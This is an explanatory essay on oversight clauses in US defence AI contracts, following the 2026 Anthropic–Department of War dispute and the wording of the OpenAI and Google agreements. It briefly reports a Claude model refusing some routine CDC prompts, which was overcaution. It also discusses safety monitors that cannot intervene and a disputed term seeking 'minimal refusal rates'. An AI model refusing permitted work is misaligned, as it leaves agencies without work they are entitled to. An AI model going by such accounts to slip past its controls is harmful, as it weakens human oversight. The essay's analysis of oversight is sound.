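# Oversight Clauses in Government AI Contracts and the Limits of Review Bodies Without a Veto

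## How governments buy AI, and where oversight enters the contract

Government agencies mostly buy access to advanced AI models instead of building them. Besides setting the price, the contract can prohibit certain uses, name the person who must approve others, require records, and specify what happens if the parties disagree. An oversight clause is a term that limits a use of an AI system or requires someone to check, approve, record or report it.

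Suppliers have long restricted what governments may do with their products. Public argument over these restrictions is newer, and much of it concerns the United States Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department broke with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, over the company's refusal to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025, so that name appears in titles and quotations.

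### From developer to user

Claude's path to military users is unusually well documented because of a lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains the model and prepares dedicated versions, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. It then gives the finished model to the department or one of its main contractors. The military has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through platforms that Anthropic's partners run.

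A government can buy AI through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a system and sells that system to the government. The software company Palantir does this with its Maven Smart System. As the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman wrote in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Claude runs inside Maven on classified networks, and the Washington Post reported that it was generating proposed targets there during the war with Iran.

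At least two agreements therefore lie between the company that made the model and the officer who uses it. Anthropic has an agreement with the integrator, and the integrator has the prime contract with the department, to which Anthropic is not a party.

Anthropic's limits enter through the first agreement, in which the partners who run the military platforms accepted a version of its usage policy, the company's list of permitted and forbidden uses. By January 2026 that version was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still ruled out the two uses over which the parties later split. Whether such a policy also binds the department depends on the prime contract between the integrator and the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, defended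 one disputed use of Claude as permitted under the "Terms of Service of their existing contract with our Prime contractor", an agreement between two companies.

The cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but it does not perform or supervise the tests. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

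The last link is between the department and its own staff. An analyst must follow the law, orders and department policy. A supplier's restriction applies to that analyst only if every agreement in the chain includes it, or if someone has built it into the software.

News of a breach would have to pass back up the same chain. Michael complained in court papers that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised the matter with a software vendor supporting the operation. The record does not show whether the concern was legal, moral or about the model's competence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company did not object to that use.

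Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the department from July 2025. Tillipman warns against reading too much into such agreements. When an integrator delivers the model, the terms governing its use in the field may be in the commercial agreement between integrator and developer, with different rights and remedies. A single department can also have many such channels. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) lists Maven, a department-wide analytics platform called Advana, and an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage as ways staff could reach commercial models.

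### The routes of purchase

Who writes the first draft of an oversight clause depends largely on how the agency buys AI. The main rulebook for US federal contracts is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Tillipman's Washington Technology article *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* covers the common purchasing routes, both under the FAR and outside it.

Agencies most often buy AI through a commercial purchase under Part 12 of the FAR. Congress and the regulators designed this route for products and services already on sale to the public, and it limits the government's power to demand terms that are not customary in the market. Negotiations start from the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy. An agency may ask for wider rights than other customers get, but the seller has to agree and will often want more money.

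Many agencies never buy AI separately. They already hold a licence for office software, and the vendor offers an AI feature such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini as an upgrade. The existing licence then governs the feature. An agency that wanted a clause specific to the AI would have to renegotiate the whole contract, so the vendor's commercial terms usually stand.

Agencies can also order from a schedule, a catalogue of master agreements negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency. The GSA settles the terms once, so if it accepted a vendor's usage policy, an agency that orders later generally cannot override that policy.

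Part 15 of the FAR gives agencies more room than any other part of the regulation to write their own terms on usage, data, transparency and governance. But the process is slow and has many procedural requirements, so agencies in a hurry tend to avoid it. The department's leadership has also told its buyers to prefer quick commercial routes.

The department uses other transaction agreements, which fall outside the FAR, for research, prototypes and some production. The two sides negotiate most of the terms, so an agency can secure broad rights of use and a supplier can add restrictions. The Contract Disputes Act, which sets the normal procedure for disputes under federal contracts, does not cover these agreements, so the parties have a dispute procedure only if they write one into the agreement.

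The last route is a subcontract through an integrator, as with Claude in Maven. The government negotiates with the integrator and the integrator negotiates with the developer, so the developer may never have bargained with the government over that particular use.

A supplier's restrictions are therefore the default on the commercial routes. Tillipman argues from the same facts that these routes, which bring in the vendor's usage policy, also make it hard for the government to obtain audit rights, transparency and protection for its own data. She thinks this second weakness matters more. Her argument is persuasive for the commercial routes but has less force for other transactions, where an agency that lacks audit rights has failed to bargain for them.

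Outsiders often cannot tell which route applied. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the department in February 2026, it used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably and did not identify the legal instrument. Without knowing the instrument, outsiders cannot determine which procedure would govern a dispute.

### Law, contract terms and technical controls

Three different things can stop a government from using a model in a particular way, and they work independently of one another.

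Public law applies whatever the contract contains. For surveillance in the United States, it includes the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The government also has its own policies, such as Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The department can rewrite a directive by itself but needs Congress to change a statute.

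A contract term binds only the parties who signed it. It can forbid something the law permits, which is what Anthropic wanted, or repeat what the law already forbids. Repeating the law is useful because a software company could hardly sue over someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but if the contract includes the same rule, the company can treat a violation as a breach of its own agreement.

Technical controls act on the AI system itself. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they can add filters, classifiers (programs that flag or block requests) and monitoring, which together with the training make up the safety stack. These controls can prevent a use when someone attempts it, which neither a statute nor a contract can do. They can also interfere with legitimate work. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial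 version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the arrangement.

An agency may want to run a model over Americans' location records that it bought from commercial data brokers, and the law may well permit this. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that his department regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data (Warren, 2026), and Anthropic argued in its negotiations that existing law was not written for what AI can do with such material. A contract term against mass surveillance could still forbid the project, but an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the system for every purpose the law allows, would not. A classifier might block the work under either contract if the supplier or the integrator had installed one and had the right to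 keep it running.

For Claude Gov, Anthropic had no such control. A limited monitor scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The court accepted that the usage policy for defence work was "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce.

### Review bodies, vetoes, overrides and reports

A clause that requires someone to check a use of AI depends on a review body, which is a person, office or board whose job is to examine proposed or current uses. Some review bodies can only advise or keep records. Others hold a veto, which means a deployment cannot lawfully go ahead until they agree.

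If the review body has no veto, the responsible official may proceed despite its objection. This is an override, and an override log records the objection and the official's name and reason. A waiver, which comes earlier, is formal permission to skip a safeguard that a rule would otherwise require. A transparency report describes, for the public or a legislature, how an agency uses AI and who checks that use, either at regular intervals or after a defined event.

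In 2026, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael made a more specific claim in a sworn declaration. He wrote that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of the two limits. That requirement would come close to a veto over those uses. The court interpreted the episode as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in the decision-making.

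### Chronology, July 2025 to November 2026

On 14 July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The department made the awards as other transactions. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, so the figure does not show what any company received.

That autumn the department and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring commercial models to the department's three million staff. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two.

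On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned the department's negotiating position into a general instruction. Two sentences in his memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), matter most for oversight clauses. The first requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The second orders the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days. The deadline was 8 July 2026. The order covers every purchase route, but it fits poorly with commercial purchases, where the seller's own terms are supposed to be the starting point.

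In the same memo, Hegseth made delivery of vendors' newest models within 30 days of public release a primary buying criterion, which leaves the department little time to examine them. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which the department must remove "blockers". He also ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. His stated reason was that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its makers and users intend).

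On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, which lets the government exclude them, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation on social media a little over an hour later. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and, by OpenAI's account, also protected the two limits Anthropic had sought. OpenAI announced amendments on 2 March,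 after public criticism.

Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, after the announcement, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Hegseth made two determinations on 3 March, one under section 3252 of Title 10, a defence procurement law, and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic had to challenge the determinations in different courts and filed both cases on 9 March. The district court in California suspended the measures before it on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

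On the morning of 1 May, the department announced agreements with seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The seven, listed in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, were SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Oracle joined a few hours later. The stated purpose was "lawful operational use". Warren complained on 6 July that Congress and the public had learned almost nothing else about the terms. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, and asked whether the department had offered any of the companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic.

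The two court cases then had opposite outcomes. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and struck down the section 3252 designation. On 25 September a panel of the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under FASCSA, which defines the risk more broadly. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the first ruling left a permanent injunction in place against the section 3252 designation, while the second allows the department to keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts.

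The exclusion applies down the supply chain, much as a usage policy does. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises that contractors and subcontractors whose agreements include the relevant FASCSA clauses may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's models in government work, and stop using them there if the department tells them to.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the administration asked the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks one is likely here because the same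 court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had appeared by 5 December 2026.

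## The wording of an oversight clause

In February 2026, OpenAI accepted the wording "all lawful purposes" but said its agreement still protected the two limits that the department had just broken with Anthropic over. Whether the agreement protected them depends on the kind of clause OpenAI obtained and on a few words in it.

### Five kinds of clause

A flat prohibition rules out a named use even where the law would allow it. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was an example. To show a breach, the supplier only has to prove that the customer did the forbidden thing, although the two sides may disagree about what the wording covers.

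A limit by reference is defined by something outside the contract, such as a statute, a directive or a company's policy. "Any lawful use" is the broadest example. Whoever writes the outside document can change the limit. When OpenAI announced its first agreement with the department in 2025, it said every use had to be consistent with OpenAI's own usage policies, so the supplier could change the limit. The 2026 terms refer instead to federal law and department policy.

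A statement of intent records what the parties expect or want without clearly promising it. For example, a contract might describe a system as "not intended" for some purpose. If the customer uses it for that purpose anyway, the supplier may have no claim for breach, though a court could still use the statement to interpret the rest of the agreement.

A process duty permits a use if someone takes certain steps, such as testing the system, getting a named person's approval or notifying the supplier. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, the blogger inrearkansas, a former CIA lawyer, prefers this kind of clause to one that relies on existing law, and would give suppliers a chance to review novel uses and withdraw their product from bad ones. Checking whether a notice went out is usually easier than establishing whether a programme amounted to mass surveillance. But a customer who completes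 every step may go ahead with a use the supplier finds abhorrent, unless the supplier's consent is one of the steps.

A right to information lets one party use audits, logs or access to the system to find out what the other is doing. It prohibits nothing, but without it a supplier may never learn that a customer has broken a prohibition. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether American forces had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

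Drafters often combine two kinds of limit in one sentence. In a ban on some use "except as permitted by law", the exception turns a flat prohibition into a limit by reference, so the ban applies only where the law does not permit the use.

### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Only parts of Anthropic's defence contracts are public, and outsiders know the wording of its two prohibitions mainly from court papers and the company's statements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for defence work had at all times "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Amodei (2026) explained what the company meant by each prohibition in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

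He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". This excluded partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine. He accepted that full autonomy might one day prove critical to national defence, but justified the ban on the grounds that current models are unreliable. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work but objected to mass domestic surveillance, even where it is still legal. His example was that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life.

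The government objected that both limits are flat prohibitions. In the memo supporting the supply chain risk designation, Michael objected that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". The department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The department objected to a private company setting the limit.

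Flat prohibitions also have unclear limits. The blogger thezvi points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, and that nobody outside the talks knows how the parties defined it. The phrase sets no threshold between watching ten people, which is not mass surveillance, and watching ten million, which is.

The weapons ban raised the problem of missile defence, where an interceptor may have to fire before a person can decide. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in December 2025 Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Anthropic said that every draft of its prohibition allowed missile defence. Michael did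 not accept that a line between defensive and offensive weapons would hold, and wrote in an email that the military saw "no distinction" between them (The Next Web, *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*, 2026). He had a point, since the same interceptor or drone can serve either purpose, and an officer in the field would have to know whether a particular use counted as defensive.

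The department's own drafts covered the same subjects in softer language. In one clause, which thezvi attributes to Michael, the department affirmed that it would "ensure appropriate human oversight is in place" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". This is a process duty, but the department decides when it applies. The department could leave out an off switch without breaking its promise if it concluded that one was inappropriate, perhaps because an enemy might find a way to use it. Amodei told Michael that the department's draft language seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

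According to Atlantic reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, the department was ready to delete "as appropriate" on the last morning before the deadline. The talks then failed over commercial data about Americans, but on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

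### OpenAI's terms of 28 February

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from the contract. They begin by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements", and established safety and oversight protocols.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) goes through this sentence phrase by phrase and finds little in it that restricts the department. "Consistent with applicable law" repeats "lawful". The department sets its own operational requirements. The protocols are the vaguest item, because none are yet well established for this technology and the military would presumably write them. Any real limit has to come from the sentences that follow.

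The next clause bars the department from using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Although the first half looks like Anthropic's prohibition, the second half makes it depend on other rules, so the reader has to find one that requires human control.

OpenAI's clause applies only where human control is required, and there may be no such requirement. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous Astral Codex Ten post that drew on advice from an expert in national security law, found no statute specifically on autonomous weapons, only department policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term that can mean different things for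 different weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A department lawyer could argue that a duty to allow appropriate judgment is not a requirement of human control, in which case the clause would never apply.

The word "independently" narrows the promise further. If a model selects a target and an officer approves it after a few seconds, the model has arguably not directed the weapon independently. The clause sets no minimum for what the officer must know or how long the review must take. The same sentence covers other high-stakes decisions, again only where existing authorities require a human to approve them.

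The extract then states that, "per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)", any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this as describing the directive without creating a new obligation. That reading is plausible because "per" identifies the directive as the source of the duty. But "must undergo" is mandatory language, and OpenAI could argue that the parties would not have copied the rule into their contract unless they meant it to bind them. On that reading, the testing requirement is a process duty, and the most concrete one in the published terms.

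For intelligence work, the February terms list the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and department directives. They also bar "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". This wording would still allow monitoring under some constraint, and the closing phrase refers back to the same laws. The former CIA lawyer behind inrearkansas considers the list another way of promising to obey the law. The one item the lawyer finds significant is the reference to directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, which the lawyer thinks favours the department. Defence intelligence units other than the National Security Agency (NSA) handle U.S. persons' private information under department procedures that no judge reviews, so the department could give the work to Army intelligence.

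The same author sees a more general problem with the word "lawful". A customer limited to lawful purposes does not breach the contract by doing something that is only arguably illegal. Commercial law usually has enough decided cases to settle what is legal, but courts have ruled on few national security questions and often decline to hear them. The department would therefore be free to act on any respectable legal argument, including one that a court might eventually have rejected.

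Besides citing these sentences, OpenAI argues that its own safeguards, cloud-only deployment and security-cleared engineers would also stop the forbidden uses.

### The additions of 2 March

The amendments OpenAI announced in March add two sentences to the published terms. The first opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", names several of those laws, and forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals".

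Those opening words may simply note that the ban accords with the law, or they may limit it to surveillance that the law already prohibits, in which case the addition gives OpenAI almost nothing new. The second sentence favours the wider meaning, because in it the department "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, said current law lets the government buy such information and analyse it with AI. A ban that covers purchased data therefore seems to go beyond the law, which is the best evidence in the published text that OpenAI obtained a flat prohibition separate from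 existing law.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the clause. Intelligence agencies may not seek to gather Americans' communications in bulk, but they may keep what they obtain incidentally. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an agency that taps an undersea cable to look for al-Qaeda and acquires data on millions of Americans. The agency can later search that data for a particular person. Officials call building such a database "gathering" and use "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching it en masse, which they say they do not do. If the department used a model on material like this, it could claim that it had not intentionally surveilled any American.

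The clause protects "U.S. persons and nationals". In surveillance law, a U.S. person is mainly a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. "Nationals" adds a small number of people from American Samoa and Swains Island. The clause does not protect foreigners on temporary visas or undocumented immigrants, even inside the United States. The former CIA lawyer thinks the strange phrase almost certainly reflects a wish to monitor undocumented immigrants, though this is a guess about motive.

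OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but it did not quote contract language for this. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, had reportedly told a colleague that the contract excluded work under Title 50, the part of federal law that governs most intelligence activity. Nolan notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency does some of its work under Title 10, which governs the military, and could analyse purchased data under that authority. Excluding only Title 50 work would leave this gap open, whereas an exclusion that names agencies would close it.

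### Whether naming a law freezes it

If the contract takes its limits from law and policy, the government might loosen those limits by changing either. OpenAI says in its published answers that the contract prevents this by referring to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so that use of its systems must meet those standards even if the government later changes them. A user on X asked Mulligan whether the department took "applicable law" to mean the law at signing or the law at the time of the action. She replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing. Her reply did not say whether the department agreed, and OpenAI's intention would count for little in a dispute unless it did.

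Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published words do not achieve what Mulligan intended. A party that promises to act lawfully must follow the law in force when it performs the contract, even if that law has changed since signing. Drafters who want a different result write a freezing clause, which says that only the laws in force at signing govern the agreement. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment contracts. OpenAI's extracts contain none, and the experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted could not recall one in government procurement.

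Howard and Versweyveld also rely on Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court refused to enforce the agreement, because private parties cannot use a contract to escape later legislation. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished that treatment. The contracts required the institutions to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations. Howard and Versweyveld take the decision to mean that this language covered future laws.

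The cases are less decisive than they suggest. The Mottleys' contract promised something that Congress later prohibited, whereas the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the government will relax a rule. A promise to keep following the old, stricter rule would not conflict with the relaxed one, since a customer can agree to do less than the law allows. Congress and the department would keep their power to change the rules, and the department would only have agreed not to use one company's product beyond the old limits. *Winstar* also partly supports OpenAI, because the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise even though Congress had been free to change the law. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce even an explicit freezing clause against the government, which is generally not liable for the effects of its public acts on its own contracts, but a relaxed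 directive would not prevent the department from following the old one.

A frozen standard is therefore possible in principle, but the wording of OpenAI's contract makes one hard to establish. Neither "all lawful purposes" nor "Department policy" in the weapons sentence has a date. The years in the names of the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 identify the statutes but don't fix a particular version of them. Only Directive 3000.09 appears with a full date, in the sentence on testing. If OpenAI persuaded a court that the date froze the directive, it would hold the department to the testing rules of January 2023 but would still have no fixed requirement of human control.

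Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says in a comment quoted by Howard and Versweyveld that the department has to follow the law and its own policy, but can change that policy whenever it wants. He is very probably right about the February text. The March sentence on purchased data is stronger, because it describes the forbidden conduct directly and would keep much of its meaning if the surveillance statutes changed.

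### Google's terms

The public details of Google's April 2026 agreement come from the technology publication The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify the report. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed the central term, "all lawful use".

The reported contract gives the department access for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes the contract's sentence on the two disputed uses. In it, the parties agree that Google's system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, and the ban on weapons extends to choosing targets. The sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

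"Is not intended for" describes a purpose. "Should not be used for" is closer to an instruction, but drafters who mean to impose a duty normally write "shall not" or "will not", as OpenAI's contract does. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Bullock told reporters that the phrase has no legal weight and that such a use would be unwelcome but not a breach. Google could reply that "the parties agree" shows a commitment by both sides, but that argument is weak because the drafters could have chosen firmer verbs.

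The last phrase, "without appropriate human oversight and control," would create problems even in a binding clause. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, observes that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person is involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The grammar also leaves it unclear whether the phrase applies to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it does, the sentence discourages mass surveillance of Americans only when nobody properly supervises it.

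Google appears to have asked for the contract to address this subject. Before the agreement, The Information reported that the company had proposed language to prevent both uses without "appropriate" human oversight and control. Published reports do not show whether its proposal used stronger verbs than the final text. After the signing, a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

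The agreement also states that it "does not confer any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Read literally, this sentence removes no prohibition. A supplier can object to a breach of contract without having a right to control operations, just as a landlord can object to subletting without running the tenant's household. But in a dispute, the department could cite the sentence to argue that every unclear restriction should be read narrowly, because a broad reading would give Google a say over lawful operations. Google's restrictions are so unclear that this argument could decide the dispute. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that his employer "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

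Hegseth would approve of this sentence. At the February meeting, he told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The sentence writes that position into a contract and leaves officials who answer to the President and Congress responsible for lawful operations.

### Purchased location data under the three contracts

The broker example shows how much these terms differ. Suppose the department buys the past year's location records for several million phones, most of them belonging to Americans, and asks a model to work out who lives with, works with and visits whom.

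The law probably allows much of this, though perhaps not all. Astral Codex Ten describes purchased data as largely unrestricted, with the main exception, from a 2018 Supreme Court decision, covering certain kinds of mobile phone location data. The project's legality could therefore depend on the type of record the broker sold. If the contract allowed "any lawful use" without further limits, the department would need only a respectable argument that its records fell outside the exception.

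Anthropic understood its prohibition on "mass surveillance of Americans" to forbid the project. Amodei had used purchased records of Americans' movements as his own example of mass surveillance. But the wording does not mention purchased data, and the department could have argued that analysing records already on the market was not surveillance. Anthropic apparently wanted to rule out that argument. Çıt reports in *Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks* that the company refused to delete a clause expressly barring the "analysis of bulk acquired data". The Decoder cites a New York Times report that Michael had pushed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including location data. Thezvi, drawing partly on unnamed sources, writes that late in the talks Anthropic offered to allow work on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence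 Surveillance Act if it did not have to analyse large amounts of commercial and public data on Americans. The project was close to the issue on which the talks broke down.

OpenAI's February terms would have allowed the department to map Americans' relationships from purchased phone data wherever the law did. According to Astral Codex Ten, which discusses only those terms, nothing in them prevents bulk analysis of purchased data. Under the March addition, the mapping is deliberate tracking by means of commercially acquired information, and the department has accepted that the clause prohibits this. The department would have a better case if it said that it was searching the records for foreign agents and had to process Americans' data to find them. The published text does not settle whether the clause allows this. The department would also have a better case if it said that its targets were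 undocumented immigrants, whom the clause does not protect.

Google's terms would not clearly forbid any version. The parties have agreed that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, but this wording may be only a statement of intent. If an officer reviewed the results, the department could say that it had provided appropriate human oversight. If Google objected to a project that the department considered lawful, the department could cite the sentence on control and veto.

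### The contract documents released in September 2026

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of defence contract papers it had obtained through a lawsuit. They are the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. Officials had heavily redacted many of them.

All four agreements contain an information-sharing provision under which the companies brief the department on how their models perform, forecast the risks of future models and comment on its plans for adopting AI. In return, the department may give them test datasets and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces. Nothing in The Intercept's account suggests that a company may inspect how the department uses its model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that companies have a conflict of interest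 when they assess the risks of their own products. The provision still gives the department a source of warnings, but the department would need independent testing to know how far to trust them.

An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, is the closest the public has come to seeing the full classified contract. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of its text. The section might require human approval for certain uses or give OpenAI access to logs. It might equally describe the department's own supervision and give OpenAI no rights. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects the limits it has announced, but it has not released the section's text.

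None of the xAI or Google papers in the release has an oversight section. This is weak evidence about what those companies eventually agreed to, because OpenAI's was the only contract for classified networks in the release, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others. Google's April terms may contain an oversight section that the public has not seen.

The most disputed page concerns how often a model may decline a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003. That version lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defines them as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". Such a term works against oversight because it would oblige the supplier to weaken one of its own technical controls. It would also be hard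 to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it keeps full discretion over its safeguards.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the department had agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told The Intercept within hours to disregard the confirmation, and days later wrote that it was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. A department spokesperson said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

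There are reasons for doubt on both sides. The Intercept had requested only final documents, none of those it received was marked as a draft, and a separate paper shows that both parties signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February. But that paper does not show which wording they signed, and both parties now give the same answer. OpenAI also concedes the more useful fact in its explanation, that the department asked for a model that would seldom refuse. The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading as the disputed passage, but the government redacted all of that section's text.

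## Safeguards the supplier runs itself

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" concerns what a model will do, while the clauses on surveillance and weapons concern what the customer may do with it. If the department breaks a contractual ban, the supplier has to find out, object and seek a remedy after the use has already happened. A filter can stop the request first, so that the department has to object and can't proceed until someone lifts the block. For this reason, Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be, on paper, the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement. A safeguard's value to the supplier depends on who can see it working and who can switch it off.

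### Trained refusals

The first layer is the model's training. The Intercept reported, for example, that the consumer version of ChatGPT will not help rank targets for drone strikes. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom, according to the appeals court's opinion, collected by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

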